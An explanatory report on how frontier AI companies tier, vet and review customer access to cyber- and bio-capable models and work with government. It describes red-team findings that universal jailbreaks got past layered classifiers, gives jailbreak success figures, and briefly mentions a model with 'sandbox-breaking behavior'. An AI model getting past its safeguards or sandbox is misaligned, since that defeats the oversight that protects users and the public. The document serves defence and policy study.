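# How frontier AI companies vet and review accounts and alert governments when they deploy highly capable models

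## What has to be protected, and who does the work

Frontier AI companies are the few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell access to these models over the internet to huge numbers of people and businesses, many of whom they know only by an email address and a payment card. Some of the models' abilities could do serious harm if misused, above all finding and exploiting software flaws and helping with work on dangerous pathogens and chemicals. Vetting and reviewing accounts means deciding who may use those abilities, checking what customers do with them, and warning officials when something goes wrong. Banks do something similar to catch money launderers, but under detailed laws, whereas AI developers in the United States do most of it under their own policies and voluntary agreements with government.

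The practice tightened in 2026 because models became good at breaking into computers. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It kept the model off general sale and gave it to some fifty organisations that build or defend widely used software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked the model overnight for a way to take control of a machine remotely, and had a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) by morning. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names this skill as a main reason for the restricted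 release. These are Anthropic's own tests, but the UK government's AI Security Institute reached a similar view. In its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeds 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. It also finished a 32-step simulated takeover of a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, a job the Institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The Institute later recorded 6 of 10 for a newer version of the same model, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives 7 of 10 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship that July. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results establish a danger to small, weakly defended networks but do not show what the models could do to a well-defended one, such as a well-run bank's.

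### How customers reach a model

Customers usually reach a model in one of three ways. An app, such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai, lets a person type to the model directly. A programming interface, or API, lets a customer's software send requests to the model, so a business can build it into a product that thousands of other people use. A cloud reseller offers the model through a cloud account the customer already has. For example, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to its partners through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, as well as its own API.

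On all of these routes, the weights, the large file of numbers that makes up the trained model, stay on servers that the developer or its reseller controls. The customer sends text in and gets text back. Because each request passes through those servers, the developer can refuse it, keep a record of it or close the account that sent it. The developer can also install a better safeguard for every customer at once, or withdraw a model altogether, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after a US government order.

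A developer that releases the weights gives all of this up. Anyone who downloads the file can run the model on their own machines, where nobody else sees the requests. They can retrain it to stop refusing, and they can keep their copy even if the developer later regrets the release. The licence may forbid misuse, but the developer cannot enforce it by closing an account.

Hosting is therefore a real protection, though probably a temporary one for any given ability. In April, Anthropic expected skills like those of Mythos Preview to spread soon, possibly to developers less interested in deploying them safely. Carlini and colleagues say the restricted release is meant to give defenders a chance to secure the most important systems before comparable models become widely available.

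### What safeguards catch and what they miss

Most of the difficulty comes from dual-use requests, which can serve defence or research as well as attack. For example, a company checking its own code and a thief checking somebody else's would both type "Find the security hole in this program". Models do not handle such requests reliably by themselves. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test of about 30 models on 600 dual-use chemistry questions. Even when models identified a question as potentially dual-use, they usually answered it.

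So developers add classifiers, smaller automated systems that flag or block harmful requests and answers. Suppose a user asks Claude Fable 5 to build a chain of exploits. A classifier stops the request and passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* explains. (Fable 5 is the general-release version of a model that Anthropic also offers to vetted partners, with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5.)

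A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier flags anyway, such as a programmer's question about a bug in her own login page. Anthropic deliberately accepts some false positives as part of what *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". It sets the classifiers to block certain requests that it knows are probably benign, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Even so, the hand-off to the weaker model happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's figure in CMOtech UK. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks.

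Recall is the share of harmful cases that a system catches. OpenAI reports that the monitoring system on GPT-5.6 has a recall of 80.6% in cybersecurity and 94.8% in biology. OpenAI built the test sets to be hard, with many borderline cases, so the miss rate in ordinary traffic may be quite different. High recall also means little without the false positive rate, because a classifier that blocks everything has a recall of 100%.

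Harmful requests are also rare, so a single flag is weak evidence against anyone. In a hypothetical set of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and a classifier catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 80 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A developer can reasonably refuse a request because of one flag, even though this will annoy some users, but banning a customer or calling the police because of it would be indefensible.

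Attackers look for jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak works for only one specific behaviour, such as explaining one type of flaw that the model would normally decline to discuss. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests, from finding flaws to writing exploits and joining them into an attack. Anthropic also recognises a minor kind, which only reaches requests inside the safety margin and so probably does no harm. OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because, it reasons, serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one has to do far more work and gets worse performance from the model.

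### Why developers stack safeguards, and why they judge accounts

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof, and the testing of GPT-5.6 supports that. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute information about its safeguards that a real attacker would lack. The Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber work in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks the Institute reported, but the Institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

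The usual approach is defence in depth, which means placing several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker has to beat all of them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes this approach, and the system card gives the details. OpenAI trains the model to refuse prohibited requests. A fast classifier then flags conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which determines what kind of threat an answer might pose, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. For higher-risk uses of the two larger models in the family, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause an answer partway through. OpenAI also reviews accounts and limits which customers get which abilities.

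OpenAI's own tests give some idea of how much blocking adds. With blocking off, the best universal jailbreak found by OpenAI's automated search let GPT-5.6 Sol complete 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark of work on software vulnerabilities. With blocking on, the model completed 10.0%, and after further fixes it completed none. The zero result covers only this jailbreak, which OpenAI already knew about.

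Stacking safeguards works only to the extent that the layers fail independently. If two layers each miss 20% of harmful requests and their misses are unrelated, 4% get past both. If they miss the same requests, 20% still get through. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason.

Account review adds evidence of how a user behaves over time. A penetration tester (someone a company pays to attack its systems) and a criminal may at first send identical messages, but within days the criminal may have tried to build exploit chains against several live systems, rewording the request after each refusal. OpenAI treats repeated attempts of this kind as grounds for action, and says that looking beyond one conversation helps it tell persistent malice from legitimate security work. A developer can also act on the account by tightening the blocking on it, inviting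 the user to apply for trusted access (a programme that relaxes some safeguards for customers who have passed checks), or suspending the account.

A single business account on the API may pass along requests from thousands of the business's own users. OpenAI lets such customers attach a safety identifier to their traffic so that it can act against one end user without cutting off the whole business. Review also requires records, which is hard to reconcile with zero data retention, a contract under which the developer does not keep a customer's prompts and answers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes business safeguards that Anthropic says can protect customers as well as zero retention does, while still letting it police malicious use.

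### Who can do what

A developer's safeguards team builds the classifiers, sets their sensitivity and repairs them when someone finds a jailbreak. Threat-intelligence staff investigate suspicious accounts and try to connect them to one another or to known criminal and state groups. Anthropic has promised to show its threat-intelligence reports to US government partners before publishing them. Lawyers decide what the company may disclose about a customer and to whom, and handle court orders and government directives. These teams can refuse, restrict or ban users, but they cannot search premises or compel anyone to prove who is using an account.

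Resellers hold the contract and billing details of the customers who come through them, so they may know who a customer is when the developer does not. They can also cut a customer off under their own terms. But each reseller is one more party the developer has to coordinate with quickly. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July 2026, it gave a date for its own services but promised to restore access on the three big clouds only "as quickly as possible".

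In the US government, developers deal most on testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024, which have since been renegotiated, as MeriTalk reported, and it signed others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Under the newer agreements, it can test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. CAISI cannot stop a release. The Commerce Department as a whole has more power because it administers export controls on most commercial technology. The government used export controls against Anthropic's models in June.

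CAISI is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its status is uncertain. *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, from the aggregator HeadTopics, says the centre has no permanent head, has stopped releasing its regular safety assessments, and reports informally to the White House. The centre still does some public work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* covers guidance it developed with two security agencies.

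The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, assigns most of the other federal roles. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence service, decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". The National Cyber Director, the president's chief adviser on cyber policy, advises on that decision and on the design of a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) oversees the defence of civilian government networks and helps operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities get defensive tools. The Treasury leads the creation of a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate how they search for software flaws and which ones to patch first. The order creates no power to require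 a licence for a new model. Outsiders cannot easily judge how the agencies divide the testing work in practice, because the White House finalised the voluntary scheme in August but had not published it in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Police and prosecutors can obtain warrants, seize equipment and arrest people, which no developer can do. The June order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But investigators see little of what happens inside an AI service unless the developer reports it or they already know enough to ask for it.

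The UK AI Security Institute tests models and safeguards by agreement with developers, but has no power to approve or forbid a release. It publishes many of its results, which people outside the companies can use to check the companies' claims.

A developer deals with these parties at different points in a model's life. The jobs run roughly in this order:

1. Set access levels, matching each set of abilities to how well the developer knows the customer.
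2. Check who the customer is and what work they have authority to do.
3. Agree the release with government.
4. Review accounts once customers are using the model.
5. Decide whether to refer a user to the police or another authority.
6. Tell officials quickly when a safeguard fails.
7. Carry out an order to withdraw the model, if one comes.

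## Deciding which abilities each kind of customer gets

To set access levels, a developer sorts tasks by the harm they could do if misused, then decides how much it must know about a customer before the model will help with each. OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of security work. Most software companies need to scan and patch their own code. Security teams also hunt for intruders, reverse-engineer malicious programs and write rules that detect attacks. A smaller number of specialists, such as penetration testers, attack systems with the owner's permission. AI developers vet these specialists most strictly before relaxing any safeguards.

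A few tasks are off limits at every level. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* for security professionals bans mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it fails), physical damage, extortion and election interference, however well Anthropic knows the customer.

### OpenAI's three levels

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organisations. By May it had three levels, which OpenAI described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

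| Level | Intended work | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 by default | General use, programming and office work | Standard safeguards, which stop exploit code even for a published flaw |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Code review, ranking flaws by urgency, malware analysis, writing detection rules, checking that patches work | No help with stealing passwords, hiding from detection, keeping a foothold in a hacked system, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems |
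| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Penetration testing, red teaming (a staged attack on an organisation) and proving under controlled conditions that a flaw is exploitable | Preview for selected defenders only, with stronger verification and controls on the account |

OpenAI illustrates the levels with a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, that its makers announced in December 2025. A user asks for a working exploit and documentation. At the default level, the user gets either a warning that the chat was flagged, with a link to the trusted access programme, or a refusal and an offer of something safer, such as a tool that checks whether the user's own software is affected. With Trusted Access, the model builds a deliberately vulnerable practice server, writes an exploit that works against it and explains how to fix the flaw.

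The user then asks the model to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines and offers to help check systems the user's organisation owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes the attack tool and reports breaking into the practice server. OpenAI's example doesn't include a break-in at a real site, so it shows which requests the model accepts but not how well the tool would work.

The request to attack the live site is worded identically at both levels and contains no evidence that the user has permission. GPT-5.5-Cyber helps because OpenAI has already approved the account. If OpenAI approved the wrong customer, or a thief has taken over an approved account, little in the conversation would reveal it.

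GPT-5.5-Cyber is also little or no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained it mainly to refuse less, and doesn't expect it to outperform GPT-5.5 on every cybersecurity test. The levels therefore control what each customer is allowed to do with skills that the model everybody uses already has. An attacker with a good jailbreak for ordinary GPT-5.5 might get much of the help that an approved penetration tester gets.

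OpenAI recommends the middle level for most security teams and suggests moving up only if they still get refusals on authorised work. This seems a sensible default for any developer because customers have to show a need for each extra ability.

### Anthropic's one model under two names

Anthropic takes the same idea further with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI trained a separate, more permissive model for its top level, whereas Anthropic changes only the safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). When the models launched in June 2026, Mythos 5 customers in Project Glasswing got the model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected biologists but leave the cybersecurity ones on. Lifting safeguards by field is better than using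 a single scale of trust, which would give a well-known drug company the ability to write exploits it doesn't need.

Fable customers who never touch the restricted subjects get essentially the full Mythos model. But an attacker who defeats Fable's classifiers also gets a model with Mythos-level skills. Anthropic tested for this before the launch through a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for finding weaknesses), in which outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in a short testing window. Anthropic says it aims to make any remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

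The boundary between the two products has since moved. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the company let the general public use the next version to find software vulnerabilities. The company still sends exploit writing, penetration testing and the scanning of compiled programs (software without its readable source code) to its Opus models. It is reasonable to loosen the limits on finding flaws first, because defenders need that ability most often, but doing so carries some risk because attackers also need to find a flaw before they can do anything else.

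### Biology

Biologists have waited longer than security workers for access. For years Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. With Fable 5 it blocked almost all questions about biology, partly because it worried that well-funded groups could disguise weapons work as ordinary research, and partly because the model had become useful for real laboratory problems. In one test, models of this class beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, without any training for the task. Gene therapy requires this skill, which might also help somebody design a dangerous virus.

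A classifier also can't easily separate beneficial biology from harmful biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

The broad block drew a quick backlash from researchers, as pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes. In August, Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's rules and retrained it, mainly to allow everyday medical and educational questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional drug development. Biologists had to use Opus models instead while Anthropic, working with the US government, enrolled the first few participants in what became the Life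 Sciences Verification Program. Members get Mythos models with safeguards adapted to professional research, while the other safeguards stay on. Life scientists can now apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have contracts with the company. OpenAI first reviews their biosafety and security controls, among other things. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause some researchers a lot of friction.

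Both companies are much more cautious here than in cybersecurity, and I think the difference is justified by how the damage is repaired.

A head start for defenders improves safety less in biology than in software. A software company can often patch a flaw within days, but a vaccine against a new pathogen takes far longer to develop, manufacture and give to people.

### A small closed group or many verified users

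The idea of controlling who uses a model, and how, is older than these programmes. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse. In a 2022 paper, the researcher Toby Shevlane coined the term "structured access" for letting people use a model through a controlled service instead of giving them the software. In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, applied the idea to hacking. It proposed "differential access", in which developers give defenders better tools than attackers can get.

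Anthropic's Project Glasswing was a closed programme. In April 2026, Anthropic admitted eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations. On 2 June it added about 150 more, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

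Anthropic's case for giving defenders access first depends on timing. In June it expected many other companies to catch up with Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. If a defender fixes a flaw before then, an attacker with a similar model can't exploit that flaw against anyone who has installed the fix. A small group of defenders can also protect many people, because much of the world runs the same operating systems, browsers and cloud services. By the April launch, Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and OpenBSD's maintainers have since patched it.

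The weak point in this argument is patching. Anthropic itself says that models now find flaws faster than people can check, disclose and fix them. CyberScoop cites a joint report in which three security organisations say they expect defenders to be overwhelmed in the near term. An organisation that knows of a thousand flaws but hasn't fixed them is hardly safer than before, and it now has a list that would help an attacker who stole it. Adding staff to fix software might therefore do more good than adding another hundred members. Some of the work doesn't need a restricted model. Customers of Claude Security, a code-scanning product that then ran on the public Opus 4.8, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

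OpenAI argued for broad access. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and rejected the idea that a company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted to decide access using objective tests, such as identity checks, which it could automate over time. It also pointed out that existing models already help attackers, so defenders can't wait for a future threshold.

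OpenAI's approach differs less from Anthropic's Glasswing than it appears to. Most of the thousands of users OpenAI approved got fewer refusals on models that were already on general sale, and only vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers could start using the more permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber. With Glasswing, Anthropic was deciding who should have a new model that it didn't yet know how to release safely.

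Closed access gives the developer power over other companies' businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. The launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, so their smaller competitors had reason to complain. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* adds that Mythos requires "a hefty wallet" as well as approval, and so widens the gap between rich and poor defenders. The complaint about price has weakened as the price per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) has fallen from $25 for Mythos Preview to $10 for Mythos 5 and $8 for Mythos 5.2. The complaint about favouritism is harder to answer unless a developer publishes its criteria and lets anyone apply.

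Broad access, by contrast, lets in more impostors, because every approval is a chance to make a mistake. If checks wrongly pass one applicant in a thousand, a programme with 50 members will probably contain no impostor, while one with 5,000 will contain about five. Thieves also have more accounts to steal, which is why OpenAI has, since June, required phishing-resistant logins for individuals who use its most permissive models. Even a closed group can include many people, since fifty large companies could easily have thousands of employees who might misuse the model or lose a password.

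Google took a third approach with Gemini 4 Carbon, widening access in stages. In late October 2026 it gave the model to a select group of cybersecurity experts and planned to add trusted partners from its Fairwind programme. Fairwind has 650 partners, including Accenture and CrowdStrike, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. Within weeks, Google had opened Carbon to developers, businesses and subscribers to its $100-a-month plan, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*. The first users had quickly found previously unknown flaws, but a few weeks is very little time to fix them. The delay probably did more to test the safeguards, which Google was still evaluating, than to give defenders a head start.

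### The levels in December 2026

In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model broadly with stronger safeguards but limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

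OpenAI has since made Trusted Access part of a product line called Daybreak, which has a Blue level for defensive work and a Red level for authorised attacks. In October, Anthropic replaced its single level of verified access with three and moved Glasswing members to the highest. All three levels include Anthropic's newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2.

| Level | Who can apply | Main work | Access to the newest models |
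|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Mythos 5.2 |
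| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Penetration testing and exploit development | Mythos 5.2 |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Mythos 5.2 |

The two companies have partly swapped positions on broad access. Anthropic started with about fifty organisations and now lets independent researchers apply to use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work. OpenAI started by arguing for broad access, but individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, so they have no ordinary way to get fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's caution is understandable given what Astra can do, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's objection in April to deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves.

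Anthropic also lets some customers benefit from Mythos without giving them unrestricted access to it. Business customers outside the verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans code and tracks repairs, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Other companies can apply to build defensive products on Anthropic's models, provided that their customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Such products could help a small hospital more than an access programme would, since the hospital may have no staff who could use a hacking model well.

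Everyone else gets Fable 5.2. It blocks fewer requests than Fable 5.1, but still sends requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research to weaker models.

### Signs that a level is wrong

A level is probably too strict if it blocks work that customers can easily do with an unrestricted model. Anthropic faced this problem in June, after a report that a user had got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration, so blocking that task would have protected almost nobody. A developer can check for this routinely by giving a sample of blocked requests to the best publicly available models and counting how many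 they complete.

A backlog of applications for the higher levels is another warning sign. Anthropic aims to answer Red Team applications within two weeks but is currently taking longer because of high demand. The delay may only mean that a new programme is popular. But if many applicants need only one or two abilities, the developer should consider moving those abilities down a level, so that people don't have to take on dangerous permissions they will never use.

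Unused permissions suggest that a level is too loose. Anthropic advises organisations to keep Specialized Access for the few people whose work is still blocked under Red Team Access, and to give no special access to staff who don't do security work. If most members of a level never use its riskiest abilities, the developer can remove those abilities with little disruption. Confirmed misuse is stronger evidence that a level is too loose, particularly if it comes from several unconnected accounts. A lack of confirmed misuse is weak reassurance, because the developer may have missed some.

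Access levels also go out of date when the model improves. Permission to "validate a vulnerability" let customers do much less with GPT-5.5 than it does with a model that can break into well-protected systems by itself. OpenAI responded by requiring Red approval for GPT-6.2 Astra, while customers at the Blue level can still get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol. A developer that automatically carries old permissions over to each new model will give its customers more power than it decided to give them.

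Confusion among customers can hide all of these signs. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that he found OpenAI's April announcement "difficult to follow". Daybreak is even more complicated. Whether a Blue customer gets fewer refusals depends on the model, sometimes on whether the customer's workspace has Red approval, and usually on a switch that is off by default. When an approved customer complains about a refusal, the AI developer first has to find out whether the level was wrong or the switch was off.

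## Checking who the customer is

Access levels protect people only if developers give them to the right customers. OpenAI expects to widen access as it becomes more confident about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. OpenAI and Anthropic collect several kinds of evidence because no single document shows all of this. They usually start with the applicant's passport or driving licence.

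### Proving who the person is

Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to check identities. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an applicant needs a physical, government-issued photo ID and a phone with a camera, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, digital driving licences or student cards. OpenAI also checks government ID and turns away people under 18.

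A successful check is good evidence that a real person with a genuine document applied for the account. It doesn't show what that person intends, since many criminals have valid passports, or who will use the account later. Much of the benefit is that bans become harder to evade. A banned user who has to show ID needs a forged document or a willing friend to open a new account, which would take only minutes if sign-up required just an email address.

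The delay is usually short. Anthropic aims to decide within two days on applications for Defense Access, its lowest level of verified access. In May, before the current levels existed, the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) described a case in which Anthropic's safeguards blocked a researcher in the morning and the company approved the researcher's application about three hours later.

When an applicant fails a check, OpenAI doesn't let its support staff override the result or explain the checks behind it. One applicant wrote on the company's forum, in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, that support had ruled out both a retry and an appeal. OpenAI now offers some applicants another attempt. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, it removed access from the individual accounts affected and invited their owners to reapply, without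 promising approval. Anthropic's arrangement looks better for appeals, because its staff can open the record held by Persona when somebody makes one.

### Proving that the organisation exists

An organisation applying to Anthropic gives its legal name, address and business registration number. An owner or administrator of the organisation's account must submit the application and show ID. If the organisation reaches Claude through a cloud reseller, the applicant also runs a command inside the cloud account to prove that they administer it. OpenAI has organisations fill in an intake form, and the signatory declares that they have authority to sign. Under OpenAI's terms for participants, a false or outdated answer is a material breach of contract.

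These steps show that a company is registered and that the applicant represents it. They are weaker evidence of what the company does, because registering a shell company is cheap and quick in many countries. Didit's *Business Verification for AI API Access* argues that the developer also needs to know who runs the company. Didit sells such checks, so it has an interest in saying this, but banking regulators reached the same view long ago.

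A US bank that takes on a company as a customer must generally identify anyone who owns 25% or more of it, along with one person who controls it. The bank must then monitor the account and report suspicious activity to the Treasury, and can face very large fines if it doesn't. AI developers' checks are less thorough. Anthropic's list of what an organisation should have ready for verification doesn't include anything about its shareholders, even though the company refuses some customers because of who owns them.

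In 2023, the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed bank-style checks on cloud customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule, under which American cloud companies would identify their foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers do the same. Both proposals concern customers who run their own software on rented machines. A threshold based on computing power would miss people who misuse a hosted model such as Claude or ChatGPT, because sending it text takes very little computing power. The requirement to identify resellers' customers would be more useful to AI developers, who have lost track of many customers through resellers.

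### Location, nationality and ownership

Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their products in China. The usual first clue to a customer's location is their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, but anyone can disguise theirs with a cheap virtual private network. In April 2026, one of Anthropic's reasons for banning an account was that the user had created it from an unsupported location, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026).

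A customer's location alone doesn't show who controls it. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that Chinese firms had kept using Claude through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic therefore barred any organisation whose ownership puts it under control from an unsupported region, including any that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such regions. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a Singapore firm, which owns all of a software business in London. The London business can't use Claude. If the Beijing company owned only 45% of the Singapore firm, the London business would fall below the threshold, but Anthropic could still refuse it if those shares carried extra votes that gave the Beijing company control.

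Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, whatever their employees would prefer. This is a reasonable ground for treating ownership itself as a risk, but subsidiaries doing ordinary work lose the service without having done anything wrong. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be among the companies affected. Anthropic must know who owns a customer before the rule gives it clear grounds to close the account, and a customer who wants to hide its owner can apply through a shell company or buy from a reseller.

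The ownership rule doesn't depend on a user's nationality, so it doesn't bar a Chinese citizen who works for a French bank. A driving licence usually doesn't show the holder's nationality either. This mattered in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign users from Anthropic's newest models. Techzine reported that the company had no immediate way to tell which users were foreign.

Anthropic applies broader tests to organisations that apply to join its cybersecurity programme. It considers the legal environment they work in, the risk that somebody could divert the model's abilities to another use, and the risk that a government could force them to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are sensible, but they leave a lot to the reviewer's judgement, and a rejected applicant would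 find it hard to prove the reviewer wrong.

### Evidence that the work is authorised

A real company with acceptable owners may still have no legitimate reason to attack computers. For Defense Access, Anthropic relies largely on the applicant's own description of its security work. For the next level, Red Team Access, it asks for much more evidence, and the kind of evidence depends on who is applying.

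| Applicant | Main evidence for Red Team Access |
|---|---|
| In-house team | Proof of a security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a bug bounty that has run for a year; the team's name, lead and size; confirmation that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and certifications, published work or a redacted test report |
| Established testing firm | One credential in the firm's own name, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for finding a published flaw |
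| Smaller testing firm | Registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certifications, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months |

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry entry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually won't be enough. Government red teams provide much the same evidence as in-house red teams, except proof of a security programme. Anthropic reviews every applicant for Specialized Access, its highest level, together with the US government.

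All this is good evidence that the applicant does security work for a living, but much weaker evidence that the owner of a given system has agreed to a test. A penetration testing firm may start on a new client every week, and Anthropic relies on the firm to have a contract each time. A developer could check some targets automatically by asking the customer to place a code on the website it wants to test, as companies that issue security certificates for websites already do. That wouldn't work for systems with no connection to the public internet, but customers would find it harder to pass off a stranger's site as a client's.

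The evidence rules favour people who already have a reputation. A six-month-old firm founded by three excellent testers can't qualify as a smaller firm, though it could get in if one of them found a flaw and had it published under the firm's name. Even a carefully redacted report may also reveal something about a client's weaknesses.

### What the approval covers

Both companies limit how approved customers may use their access. By default, Anthropic's customers may use it only on their own organisation's code, products and infrastructure. A security firm that wants to use its access for clients needs separate approval for each service it offers. OpenAI forbids customers from reselling Daybreak access or building it into products for outsiders, and tells them to use the organisation, workspace and project named in their approval.

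Some of these limits are technical. If an organisation puts more people on Red Team Access than Anthropic allows, all of its workspaces lose access until it returns to the limit. Classifiers also still block certain work. In an approval letter that Fintable (2026) published, Anthropic tells the customer that ransomware development will stay blocked regardless of the customer's status in the programme, and offers a form for reporting false positives.

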